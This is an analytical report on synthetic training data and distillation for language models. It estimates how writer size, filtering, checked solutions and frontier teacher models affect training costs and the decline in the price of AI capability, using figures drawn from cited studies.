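| Niklaus and colleagues, 6.2 billion | 14.4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | – | 17.1 | 16.7 |

The lower rows come from *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), which used Google's Gemma 3 models to turn web pages into mathematics problems. Repeated runs differed by up to about half a point, so the 1-billion-parameter model's lead over the largest one may be chance. The smallest model produced clearly worse data, but increasing size beyond a billion parameters brought no reliable benefit. Kang and colleagues found a higher threshold. In their tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced better data than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one was no better,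 and was consistently worse at rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia.

A model's general ability is a poor predictor of how well it rewrites text for training. *BeyondWeb* compared four rewriting models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark score of the four, but the student model trained on its text scored highest. The students' scores differed by only one point.

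Variety in the synthetic texts may matter more than how well the model writing them follows instructions. Niklaus and colleagues asked two 1.7-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM2, to write mathematics problems with solutions. Qwen3 followed the instructions every time, whereas only 68% of SmolLM2's texts contained complete solutions. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's texts scored higher, averaging 16.6 across four kinds of rewriting, compared with 14.5 for those trained on Qwen3's. Qwen3 had begun 7,619 of 10,000 texts the same way. SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting, which may explain some of the difference.

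A harder task can still need a larger writer. REWIRE, a 2025 method, prompts the writer to work out what a poor page is meant to do, plan an improvement and then rewrite it as an expert. Its developers used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and argued that a large writer was necessary. When Niklaus and colleagues tried the same prompt with Gemma, the student's score rose from 13.7 with a 1-billion-parameter writer to 14.6 with a 4-billion-parameter one. But giving the smaller writer simpler prompts raised the score more, to 14.8 when it made tables and 15.3 when it made mathematics problems.

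### When rewriting costs more than it saves

These comparisons leave out the compute that the writer uses, which is about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, compared with six for each token of training. If the rewritten text is as long as the original, and the student reads it once, rewriting adds this fraction to the cost of training:

extra cost = (4 × N_W × f × D) / (6 × N_S × D) = (2/3) × f × N_W / N_S

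N_W and N_S are the numbers of parameters in the writer and the student, D is the number of training tokens, and f is the synthetic share of those tokens. For a student with 8 billion parameters and a third of its text synthetic, a 1-billion-parameter writer adds 3% to the compute, an 8-billion one adds 22%, and a 70-billion one adds 194%. If rewriting makes training five times faster than a full run on web text, and the writer rewrites only what the shorter run needs, the net reduction in compute is almost fivefold with the smallest writer and less than twofold with the largest.

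Developers can spread this cost over many student models by publishing the text. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to write a free dataset of 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU hours, or about $29,000 at $2 an hour. REWIRE's 400 billion tokens took about 352,000 GPU hours, which would cost about $700,000 at the same rate.

All this evidence comes from students with at most eight billion parameters. Kang and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that larger students tolerate a smaller share of synthetic text. Some of the gain on tests may also come from familiarity with the tests' format. When Niklaus and colleagues trained students on tables with questions, scores on one reading-comprehension test rose by 18.7 points, while scores on a common-sense test fell.

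### Whether small writers pass on hidden knowledge

Even a small model used to rewrite text has usually trained on far more text than the student models in these experiments. It may add facts that the original page did not contain, in which case rewriting would in effect be distillation. *BeyondWeb* acknowledges this problem in a trial where a Llama model wrote continuations of human documents. The continuations worked as well as an equal amount of fresh web text, but Llama may have been drawing on its own knowledge.

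To study training when real text is scarce, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of web text. Adding 32 rewrites of each document by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reduced the small models' prediction error on ordinary web text as much as using 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised this multiplier to 1.64. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations of how one leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

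If the students gained only because Llama was much stronger, a stronger student should gain less. Kim and colleagues made the student five times larger, and it gained more. They also cite an experiment in which the same Llama model improved on a factual task by training on its own rewrites of the source material. They are less sure that the inserted explanations would help without a stronger model, since the model writing them can add more of its own knowledge.

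One theoretical objection to this kind of self-improvement comes from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. It implies that a model trained on a body of text can't add information about the world that the text lacked. But a student model doesn't learn everything in a text on the first pass, so restating a fact in several ways can help it learn what was already there. Slightly blurred copies of photographs help train image-recognition systems in a similar way.

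### Choosing pages instead of writing them

Filtering adds no new content, so the model doing it only has to recognise good text. It also doesn't have to process the whole web. For phi-4, Microsoft used a language model to label about a million examples, then trained small classifiers on those labels to filter the rest.

Niklaus and colleagues used pages rated from 0 to 5 for educational value with help from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, an open-weight model from 2024. Students scored 11.8 after training on pages rated 4 or 5, and 8.8 on pages rated 0 or 1. The researchers did not compare raters of different strengths, but Llama 3 was clearly good enough to make a large difference.

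Rewriting can also make some of the rejected pages useful. When Niklaus and colleagues turned the low-rated pages into tutorials and mixed these in equal parts with the good pages, students trained on the mix scored 13.0, higher than those trained on the good pages alone.

### Checked solutions

A model can write training text that is better than its usual output if something else filters out its bad attempts. Zelikman and colleagues showed this in *STaR* (2022) with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They had GPT-J write out its reasoning for multiple-choice questions with known answers, and kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. When GPT-J got a question wrong, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that would reach it. They fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning they had kept, then repeated the process with the improved model. GPT-J reached 72.5%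 on a test of common sense, compared with 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%.

No stronger model had to write anything, because the known answers supplied the extra information. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on the same source of information. How well it works depends on both the writer and the check:

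share of kept solutions that are correct = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the share of attempts that are correct, and a and b are the shares of correct and incorrect attempts that pass the check. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts are correct, and the check passes 95% of correct attempts and 5% of incorrect ones. Then 83% of the attempts the developer keeps are correct. If the check passes half of the incorrect attempts, that figure falls to 32%.

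A weak model is a handicap in writing synthetic data, even with a good check on its solutions. If the model solves only 5% of the problems, half of the solutions that pass the check will be wrong. If it solves none, it needs easier problems or a stronger model's solutions to start from, as in reinforcement learning.

Checking answers also doesn't catch all bad reasoning. In *STaR*, the model could reason badly, still choose the correct multiple-choice answer, and pass the check. For tasks with no known answer, such as writing essays or giving advice, a frontier model may be more useful for judging the data than for writing it.

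### Why training on model-written text need not end in collapse

Model collapse is the decline that can follow when successive generations of models train on text from earlier ones. Rare content disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand human documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If none does, a second model trained only on those documents can't learn it, and neither can any model trained only on the second model's text. The problem is worse with real models because they tend to favour common phrases over unusual ones.

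Kang and colleagues describe a 2024 theoretical paper in which synthetic text harmed a small model even when it made up only 1% of the training data. In their own experiments, they found no such harm from rewritten text, but their results with textbooks were closer to the theory's predictions.

Keeping human text in the mixture helps because the second model can still learn facts from it that the first model left out. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, student models trained only on synthetic tutorials scored 12.3, compared with 14.3 when half the text came from ordinary web pages. Rewriting human documents also offers some protection, since each new text starts from a different document.

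Researchers disagree about what share of training text should be synthetic. Kang and colleagues found that about 30% usually minimised errors in predicting human text. Niklaus and colleagues got the highest test scores with 60–80%. Much of the synthetic text resembles the many questions and answers in those tests, so test scores probably favour a larger share.

Checking answers counters collapse in a different way. A model that trains on all its own solutions repeats its mistakes, but running the code and discarding the solutions that fail removes many of those mistakes in every generation. Checking doesn't preserve variety, however. If a model solves every problem by the same method, all its solutions may pass, and less common methods will disappear from the data.

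Both studies trained students on synthetic text for only one generation, so they can't rule out a slow decline over many generations, especially as more of the "human" text on the web comes from models.

### What followers could keep without a frontier writer

If the leaders cut off access to their models, followers could keep most of the savings from rewriting and filtering. Free models with one to eight billion parameters already rewrite text about as well as larger ones. Followers could also keep producing checked solutions to mathematics and programming problems, as long as their own models can solve some of them.

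Without frontier models as teachers, followers would lose access to new explanations of things missing from their own data, and to the best available judge of work that no program can check. As with other kinds of teaching, an older open model could replace much of what they lose, unless they are working near the frontier.

The dependence is greater compared with a world in which nobody had ever trained a frontier model, because some of the small models that write synthetic data learned from larger ones. Google trained its Gemma 3 models by distillation, for example. But a follower that can afford a model like DeepSeek-V3 could train its own small model to rewrite text. Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on as much text as V3 would take about a fifth of V3's compute, and a 1-billion-parameter model would take about 3%. The follower would still have to teach the model to follow instructions,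 using examples written by people, but it could then use the same rewriter for every later model.

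## How leading developers turn their own flagship models into cheap ones

A follower that trained one rewriter and used it for every later model would spread the cost of that rewriter over many models. Leading developers do this on a much larger scale with their flagships, their largest and most capable models. A flagship is expensive to train and run, but its owner can use it to teach a range of smaller models and sell those cheaply.

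Much of the drop in the price of older capability reaches customers through these small models. In July 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a model in its cheapest tier. It solved 54.2% of the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models*, while Gemini 3 Flash, a larger model released seven months earlier, solved 49.6%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) lists its price as $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic charged $1 and $5 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

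The price of a model tier can rise even while the price of a given level of capability falls. Output from the previous Flash-Lite cost only $1.50 per million tokens, but it solved just 38.3% of the same programming tasks. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash, one tier up, cost three times as much as its predecessor.

### What developers have disclosed

Google writes in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that it used distillation for the models of "Flash size and below", as it had for the Gemini 1.5 series. It also used distillation for its open-weight Gemma models. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes training the smaller models on a large teacher's output probabilities. One of these, Gemma 2 9B, came close to GPT-4 with about a fiftieth of the compute, not counting the teacher's.

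*The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Meta's release of two models, Scout and Maverick, each with 17 billion active parameters. It also previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 288 billion active parameters and nearly two trillion in total. Meta credited distillation from Behemoth for the quality of both smaller models, and a later review, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), also describes Behemoth as their teacher. But Meta's technical explanation covers only Maverick. It reports "substantial quality improvements" but gives no scores for a version trained without a teacher.

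Alibaba gave the fullest account in its *Qwen3 Technical Report*. The two flagships, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, went through four stages of post-training. The first two taught them to reason, and the other two taught them to answer with or without a long reasoning trace and to handle a wider range of tasks. Alibaba skipped this process for the six smaller models and trained them first on the flagships' text, then through on-policy distillation, in which the flagships scored the smaller models' own answers. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers models that also read images, Alibaba again credits distillation with producing small models at "remarkably reduced costs and efforts".

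Alibaba's small models still needed ordinary pretraining, so using the flagships as teachers saved Alibaba only part of the work. For the 8-billion-parameter model, on-policy distillation saved compute equal to only about 1% of what pretraining used. Saving staff time may have mattered more, since Alibaba ran its full post-training process for two models instead of eight. Google and Meta used their teachers during pretraining, where there is far more compute to save.

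Anthropic has said that frontier labs "routinely distill their own models" into cheaper versions for customers, but it did not say which Claude models it had made that way. The evidence on OpenAI's mini models is indirect. Epoch AI treats them as distilled and estimates their size from their speed. But running a model on more chips also makes it faster, so speed is an imperfect guide to size, and it isn't evidence of how the model was trained. However, Epoch AI notes that the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall, as distilled models tend to.

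### What an owner can do with its own model

The owner of a closed model can train students on the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token, but storing them all takes a lot of space. With 250,000 possible tokens and two bytes per probability, a trillion tokens of training text would need 500 petabytes. Google therefore keeps only a small number of the teacher's probabilities at each position. If it kept 20, at six bytes each, the same text would need 120 terabytes. Google still describes this as a significant extra burden, but considers it worthwhile because its small models improve.

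Calculating the teacher's probabilities can take more compute than training the student. Running a model takes about a third as much compute as training it on the same text, so running Behemoth over Maverick's training text would take 288 / (3 × 17), or about 5.6, times as much compute as training Maverick. Meta avoided most of this computation by training the two models together, which it calls codistillation. Training Behemoth already involved calculating its probabilities for each token, so Maverick could learn from them. Meta had to run Behemoth separately only for text that it added to Maverick's training.

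Codistillation also lets a developer finish the student before the teacher. Meta released Maverick while Behemoth was still training, so no competitor could have queried Behemoth before Maverick's release. Epoch AI later noted reports that Meta had discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a closed model. A flagship can therefore be useful as a teacher even if its developer never releases it.

Other companies may also use unreleased models as teachers. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that frontier labs keep some models for internal use only, to generate synthetic data. Google's release dates are compatible with this. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists six new Flash and Flash-Lite language models, but no new Pro model, between Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn. In July, The Decoder reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in training. Google may have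 used an unfinished version of that model to teach the Flash models, or relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro and better training data.

A developer also has access to its own model's full reasoning traces. Google Cloud sells a *Gemini Distillation Service* that trains another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on both the answers and the "raw thoughts" of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The customer gets a cheaper model specialized for its needs.

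On-policy distillation requires the teacher to run throughout training. Wu and colleagues estimate that using DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher would take at least one extra server, whereas their whole reinforcement-learning process could run on a single server with eight GPUs. A company that runs its flagship for customers already has the systems needed to run it as a teacher.

### Cutting a small model out of a large one

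A developer that has the teacher's parameters can build the student from them instead of starting from random numbers. It can prune the teacher, removing the parts that contribute least, and then use distillation to recover lost performance. Pruning can remove whole layers or make every layer narrower. To decide what to remove, the developer runs sample text through the model and measures how active each part is.

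Nvidia tested this combination in 2024 on Nemotron-4, a model with 15 billion parameters. It cut the model down to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters to make the Minitron models. These needed up to 40 times less training text than models of the same size trained from scratch, because pruning preserved most of what the teacher had learned.

But Nvidia reported that compute for the whole family of three models fell only 1.8-fold. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. If each model trains on the same amount of text, compute is proportional to the number of parameters, so training all three separately takes 15 + 8 + 4 = 27 units. With pruning, the large model still takes 15 units, while the small ones together take (8 + 4) / 40 = 0.3 units. The total falls from 27 to 15.3 units, nearly all of it for the large model, which Nvidia has to train before pruning it.

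Developers other than a model's owner can prune it if its parameters are public. Nvidia later applied the same method to Meta's Llama 3.1. For closed models, the owner's advantage in accuracy may also be smaller than it seems, since Xie and colleagues found that carefully chosen text from the teacher worked nearly as well as its probabilities. Unreleased teachers and hidden reasoning traces are harder to replace.

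### Who pays for the flagship

The cost of a small model depends on whether the cost of training its teacher is counted. In an example with invented numbers, a developer spends $300 million training a flagship and $10 million distilling it into a small model, including the cost of running the flagship as a teacher. Training an equally good small model without a teacher would cost $60 million.

| Number of small models | Flagship plus distillation | Each small model trained alone | Cost per small model if they share the whole cost of the flagship |
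| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $310 million | $60 million | $310 million |
| 3 | $330 million | $180 million | $110 million |
| 6 | $360 million | $360 million | $60 million |
| 10 | $400 million | $600 million | $40 million |

If the developer wants only small models, the flagship pays for itself once there are more than six of them. In practice, the flagship also has customers of its own. The break-even number of small models is then:

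n = (F − R) / (S − d)

A developer can train a flagship and distill small models from it, or train each small model alone. The cost of the first option includes training the flagship, minus what the flagship earns after running costs. If the flagship earns nothing, the two options break even at six small models. If it earns $200 million, they break even at two. If it earns $300 million or more, distillation is cheaper from the first small model.

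The developer could truthfully say that its newest small model cost $10 million. That is the right figure for deciding whether to make another one, because the $300 million for the teacher has already been spent. But a newcomer would have to spend more to reach the same level, either $60 million without a teacher or $310 million if it had to build the same teacher for a single student.

In a real case, S is the least certain number. Small models have done poorly when trained to reason through reinforcement learning alone, so an equally good model might cost far more than $60 million without a teacher, or be unattainable. If each one cost $160 million, two small models would be enough to justify the flagship even if the flagship earned nothing.

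For customers, the training cost may matter less than the size of the finished model. If the developer sells 50 trillion output tokens from one small model, $10 million of training adds 20 cents to the cost of each million tokens, and $60 million adds $1.20. If a good teacher lets the developer use a smaller model, every token also costs less to produce. Google says distillation gives its Flash models high quality at a lower running cost.

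### When the small model overtakes the flagship

A company's cheaper model sometimes beats its older flagship. The table compares Qwen2.5-72B, Alibaba's flagship non-reasoning model of late 2024, with two of the distilled Qwen3 models released about seven months later. All three answered without long reasoning traces.

| Test (% correct) | Qwen2.5-72B (72 billion active parameters) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (3 billion active) | Qwen3-4B (4 billion active) |
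| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Redux (academic knowledge) | 86.8 | 84.1 | 77.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0 | 54.8 | 41.7 |
| MATH-500 | 83.6 | 89.8 | 84.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 18.9 | 32.8 | 25.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 30.7 | 29.8 | 21.3 |

The 30-billion-parameter model uses one twenty-fourth as many parameters per token as the old flagship, but it is clearly better at mathematics and science and nearly as good at programming. Even the 4-billion-parameter model is better at mathematics than the old flagship. Both have less knowledge than the old flagship, as expected for models of their size.

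Distillation can't explain all of this progress. Alibaba also compared models after pretraining alone, before it distilled anything from the new flagships. The new 32-billion-parameter model beat the old 72-billion-parameter one on 10 of 15 tests, so better pretraining must have contributed a great deal.

But the older models had helped train the new flagships. Alibaba used Qwen2.5-72B to filter questions and grade answers, and QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, to write the first worked solutions. Part of what Alibaba spent on one generation therefore made the next one cheaper, which the invented example leaves out.

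Google's recent models overtook one another much faster. *Google releases Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a lower-cost model said to outscore Argon* (Riley, 2026) reports that Hydrogen scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Argon, a frontier model announced six weeks earlier, scored 50. Hydrogen reached 54 with more thinking time. It costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, and even users of the free Gemini app have access to it. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Neon had slightly outscored Gemini 4 Carbon, a flagship from late October, and cost about 17% less per task.

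Google had Carbon by the time it released Hydrogen, so Hydrogen may have had a better teacher than Argon. But Riley doesn't report how Google trained Hydrogen, and a one-point lead on one index could easily disappear on another.

A smaller model overtaking a larger one from the same company is weak evidence of distillation unless the company confirms it. Lambert, for instance, says that Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Claude Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus, and he thinks this happened with Sonnet 3.5. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not involved any larger or more expensive model. Lambert may have had a different version in mind, or Anthropic may have found better ways to train a medium-sized model.

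### What would continue if outsiders lost access

A leading developer that blocks suspicious accounts, hides reasoning traces or withholds a flagship from the public can still use that flagship as a teacher itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be competing for customers who want cheap models, so each would have a reason to keep distilling and to pass on some of the savings. Blocking outsiders would therefore leave the part of the price decline that comes from developers distilling their own models largely intact.

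Cheap replication would be more vulnerable if leading developers stopped building flagships. Developers could still use the existing flagships as teachers, so small models could keep getting closer to the level of the last one. To go much further, developers would have to rely on reinforcement learning, better data and better designs. In the invented example, each new small model would then cost $60 million instead of $10 million.

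However, they might not need a full-sized flagship to avoid that. In a trial with 300 billion tokens of training text, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* found that a student taught by a 3.8-billion-parameter model did better on practical tests than one taught by an 8-billion-parameter model. Those models are tiny by frontier standards, but Alibaba also used its 32-billion-parameter model as a teacher alongside the much larger one. A developer that only wanted cheap models could train a medium-sized teacher instead of a flagship. If that teacher cost $100 million and worked as well as the $300 million flagship, it would break even after two small models, even if no customers used it directly.

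## How much of the cost decline can be put down to frontier teachers

What a teacher is worth depends on what the same model would have cost without one. Developers rarely find out, because they train each model only once. A rough estimate is still possible. The fall in the cost of reaching an old level of capability is a product of several factors:

fall in cost = hardware × algorithms × data × teacher saving

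Each factor is a number that divides the cost. Hardware covers cheaper computation, algorithms cover getting more from each operation, and data covers better training text that doesn't come from a stronger model. If chips cost a third as much and a teacher cuts the computation needed to a quarter, the total cost falls to a twelfth.

Suppose the cost of matching some model falls from $100 million to $1 million in three years. These numbers are invented, as is the split: a fourfold saving from teachers and a 25-fold saving from everything else. Counting in dollars gives a different answer depending on which saving comes first. If the teacher comes first, it saves $75 million of the $99 million. If it comes last, it takes the cost from $4 million to $1 million and saves only $3 million. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so each factor gets the same share in either order:

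teachers' share = ln(teacher saving) / ln(total fall in cost)

Here the share is ln 4 / ln 100, or about 30%. Without teachers, the cost would have fallen 25-fold.

| Teacher saving | Share of a 100-fold fall | Fall without teachers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 15% | 50-fold |
| 3-fold | 24% | 33-fold |
| 4-fold | 30% | 25-fold |
| 6-fold | 39% | 17-fold |
| 10-fold | 50% | 10-fold |

A 30% share doesn't mean that the model would cost 30% more without teachers. It would cost four times as much.

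*Algorithmic progress in language models* uses the same arithmetic for the transformer. It estimates that the transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold, out of a total gain from algorithms of roughly 20,000-fold. On a log scale, the transformer's share of that gain is about 20% (ln 7 / ln 20,000).

### Splitting up a real fall in cost

Steven Byrnes tries to fully break down the cost decline in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project for training language models, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a roughly 600-fold drop. The shares below follow from Byrnes's factors.

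| Factor | Byrnes's guess | Share of the fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold | 25% |
| Tuning for particular chips and setups | 2.5-fold | 14% |
| Better data | 8-fold | 33% |

Byrnes offers these as numbers that could plausibly multiply to 600, and says he didn't check them in detail. An earlier version of the post allowed up to 20-fold for tuning. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that large training runs haven't become much better at using their chips' capacity. One run in 2019 reached 30% of its chip's theoretical speed, and two in 2024 reached between 38% and 55%. Because the factors must multiply to 600, an overestimate of one implies an underestimate of another.

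The breakdown doesn't list teachers separately, but the data line probably includes a teacher's contribution. Nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational value by a filter trained on Llama 3's ratings. Some of the eightfold gain from data therefore came from a stronger model, though that model was free and was used only to rate pages. Even if the whole gain came from that model, the teacher's share of the cost decline would be 33%.

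The larger estimates have the same ambiguity. Epoch AI thinks most software progress may be progress in data, and considers synthetic data and distillation the best argument for this. But it isn't sure they explain enough of the progress, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

### A one-time drop or a steeper curve

The saving from using a teacher can lower the cost curve once or make it steeper. The next table continues the invented example, with costs in millions of dollars. In one case the saving stays fourfold from the first year onward. In the other it grows by a factor of 1.59 a year and reaches fourfold in the third year.

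| Years after the level was first reached | No teachers | Constant fourfold saving | Growing saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 34 | 8.6 | 22 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

After three years, a constant saving from teachers and a growing one have reduced the cost by the same amount, and teachers account for 30% of the fall in both cases. But with the growing saving the cost falls 4.6-fold every year, while with the constant saving it falls 2.9-fold a year from the first year on, the same rate as without teachers.

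If the saving is constant, the teachers' share also depends on the period measured, so a share is incomplete without its period. In this example, it falls from 56% after one year to 30% after three and 18% after six.

The saving from distillation can't easily keep growing. To keep speeding up the cost decline by the same amount, it would have to grow from fourfold after three years to 16-fold after six and 64-fold after nine. Epoch AI doubts that distillation saves even tenfold across a broad range of abilities. Once the saving stops growing, the cost falls only as fast as improvements in hardware, algorithms and data allow.

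It is hard to tell from the years since 2023 whether frontier teachers lowered costs once or made them fall faster. Developers went from hardly using other models' text to using it widely, and teachers that write out their reasoning arrived partway through this period. A one-time drop that reached different developers and skills at different times would look like a faster decline for several years.

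How quickly followers catch up also doesn't show how much of the cost decline comes from frontier teachers. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models are matching each new kind of closed model sooner. Growing savings from using teachers could explain this, but so could followers' growing experience and computing power. On Epoch AI's capability index, however, the average lag of open models has barely changed.

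### Progress before there were useful teachers

One way to isolate the effect of teachers is to compare progress before and after they became available. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 2012 to 2023, has the best data on the earlier period. Few of its 231 models can have been trained on text generated by another model, since ChatGPT wasn't released until November 2022.

The study fits a formula for prediction error in which the effect of time is separate from the effect of size:

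L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, Y is the year and Y₀ is a reference year. The other letters are constants the researchers fit to the data. If a and b are positive, a model of the same size trained on the same amount of text does better each year. The researchers use these constants to work out how quickly the required parameters and tokens halve. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the required compute declines at the sum of the two rates.

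The compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall per year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a 6.3- to 1.8-fold fall per year. Epoch AI gives a wider interval of 1.5- to 64-fold per year, based on updated data. Parker Whitfill has argued that the method's assumptions could make the growth rate up to nine times too high.

If teachers caused all the acceleration since then, dividing a later rate by 2.7 would give their yearly contribution. The results below cover two years.

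| Estimate for the later period | Fall in compute per year | Teacher saving implied over two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 5-fold |
| MIRI, median of its fitted lines | 16-fold | 35-fold |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | about 500-fold |

The table's second estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The comparison puts the saving from teachers anywhere from almost nothing to 500-fold, so it doesn't show how large the saving is. The two largest figures are also far above anything that experiments with teachers have found for general ability.

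Much else changed from 2023 on. Epoch AI's survey estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics tests, and the earlier study covers only pretraining. That study also measures how well models predict text, while the later studies use test scores, which developers can train for. A reader commenting on MIRI's estimate gave training for the tests, and test questions leaking into training data, as reasons to think the rate was too high. MIRI's author agreed that both were important limitations, and gave an overall guess of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of two- to 200-fold.

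With a different baseline, teachers could account for more of the decline. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that algorithms improve about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. Byrnes guesses that core learning algorithms, apart from the transformer itself, have improved by only about 30% a year since 2018. Subtracting either rate from a later rate of decline leaves a large remainder, but that remainder includes every improvement in data, whether or not it involved a teacher.

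An older case shows why the unexplained part of a cost decline shouldn't automatically be put down to teachers. The commenter who disputed Byrnes's estimate pointed to Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that matched two families of models from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. According to the comment, none of the three used distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data had about 20 times more text from books, although better-tuned training could also explain the result.

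### Developers with no known teacher

It may be better to compare models from the same period, some with teachers and some without. Ho and colleagues come closest to doing this, because they estimate the rate of progress both with and without distilled models. They assume that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. They find k from families of models that differ mainly in size, then see how fast b rises over time. Without distilled models, k averages 0.168 and b rises by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year. When they include distilled models, they get about fivefold.

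Small, efficient models matter more for the trailing edge than the most capable models do. Ho and colleagues also track the models with the highest b at each date. The estimates depend heavily on which of Meta's model families is used to estimate k, but they barely change when distilled models are left out of the data.

| Family used to find k | Yearly fall in compute, without distilled models | With distilled models |
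| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 8-fold | 9-fold |
| Llama 2 | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 30-fold | 30-fold |

Teachers could still lower costs, because these are slopes and a constant saving wouldn't change them. Some of the models without a known teacher may also have had one, which would make the two columns more alike. Ho and colleagues point out that companies often don't disclose distillation, that many recent models probably trained on some synthetic data, and that even OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

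By the same formula, the saving is hard to detect. If k is 0.168, a fourfold saving raises a model's score by 0.168 × ln 4, or 0.23. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 a year, so this equals about five months of progress, and companies differ by that much for many other reasons.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides efficiency gains into progress that all developers share, advantages specific to one company, and advantages specific to one model. In mathematics, shared progress raised efficiency about 11-fold, but a model at the 90th percentile of model-specific efficiency is 186 times as efficient as one at the 10th percentile. A teacher could contribute to shared progress if every developer uses one, to a company's advantage if only that company does, and to a model's advantage if a company distills only its small models.

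There may be no group of Chinese labs without a frontier teacher to compare with the labs that distill. Interconnected argued that independent labs distill because they are desperate for good data, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from the parent company's other products. Those labs seemed to offer a natural comparison because Anthropic hadn't accused any of them of distillation at the time, but Anthropic later accused Alibaba of the largest campaign of all.

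Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and its distilled successor Qwen3-30B-A3B are more informative. MIRI calculates that the newer model took about a tenth of the compute to train, but found that the two performed very similarly after pretraining, before Alibaba's flagship models had taught the newer one. Most of the tenfold saving in reaching that level of performance therefore didn't come from this distillation, which later took the newer model well past the older one. However, Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write some of Qwen3's pretraining text, so the comparison after pretraining doesn't completely exclude the effect of teachers.

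### Training the same model with and without a teacher

The cleanest way to measure a teacher's contribution is to train the same model twice, once with a teacher and once without, but otherwise identically. Small-scale experiments of this kind suggest that a teacher brings a several-fold saving, but CNAS says outsiders can't repeat them on a leading Chinese model. They lack the model and its data, and they would have to collect the distilled text from every American company that served the requests. CNAS also cites an Epoch AI projection that the cost of training runs at that scale will exceed $1 billion by 2027.

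The result might also go out of date quickly, as companies find new uses for American models. CNAS expects a model that grades answers to have a very different effect on problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve than on problems that take 10 million. It suggests closer study of what Chinese developers say to one another, investigation of the companies that resell access, and more controlled experiments at several scales, the only one of the three that would measure the saving directly.

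A saving from such an experiment still has to be converted before it can go into the breakdown, because it usually applies to one stage of training. If that stage takes a fraction p of the compute and the teacher makes it s times cheaper, the saving on the whole run is:

whole-run saving = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

MIRI believes that post-training takes less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for most of the models in its data. If post-training takes a tenth of a run's compute and a teacher cuts that part tenfold, the total falls only 1.1-fold. If post-training takes half the compute, as it might in a model that relies heavily on reinforcement learning, the same cut reduces the total 1.8-fold. A teacher can reduce total compute several-fold only if it also lets the developer reach the same level with a smaller model or less pretraining text.

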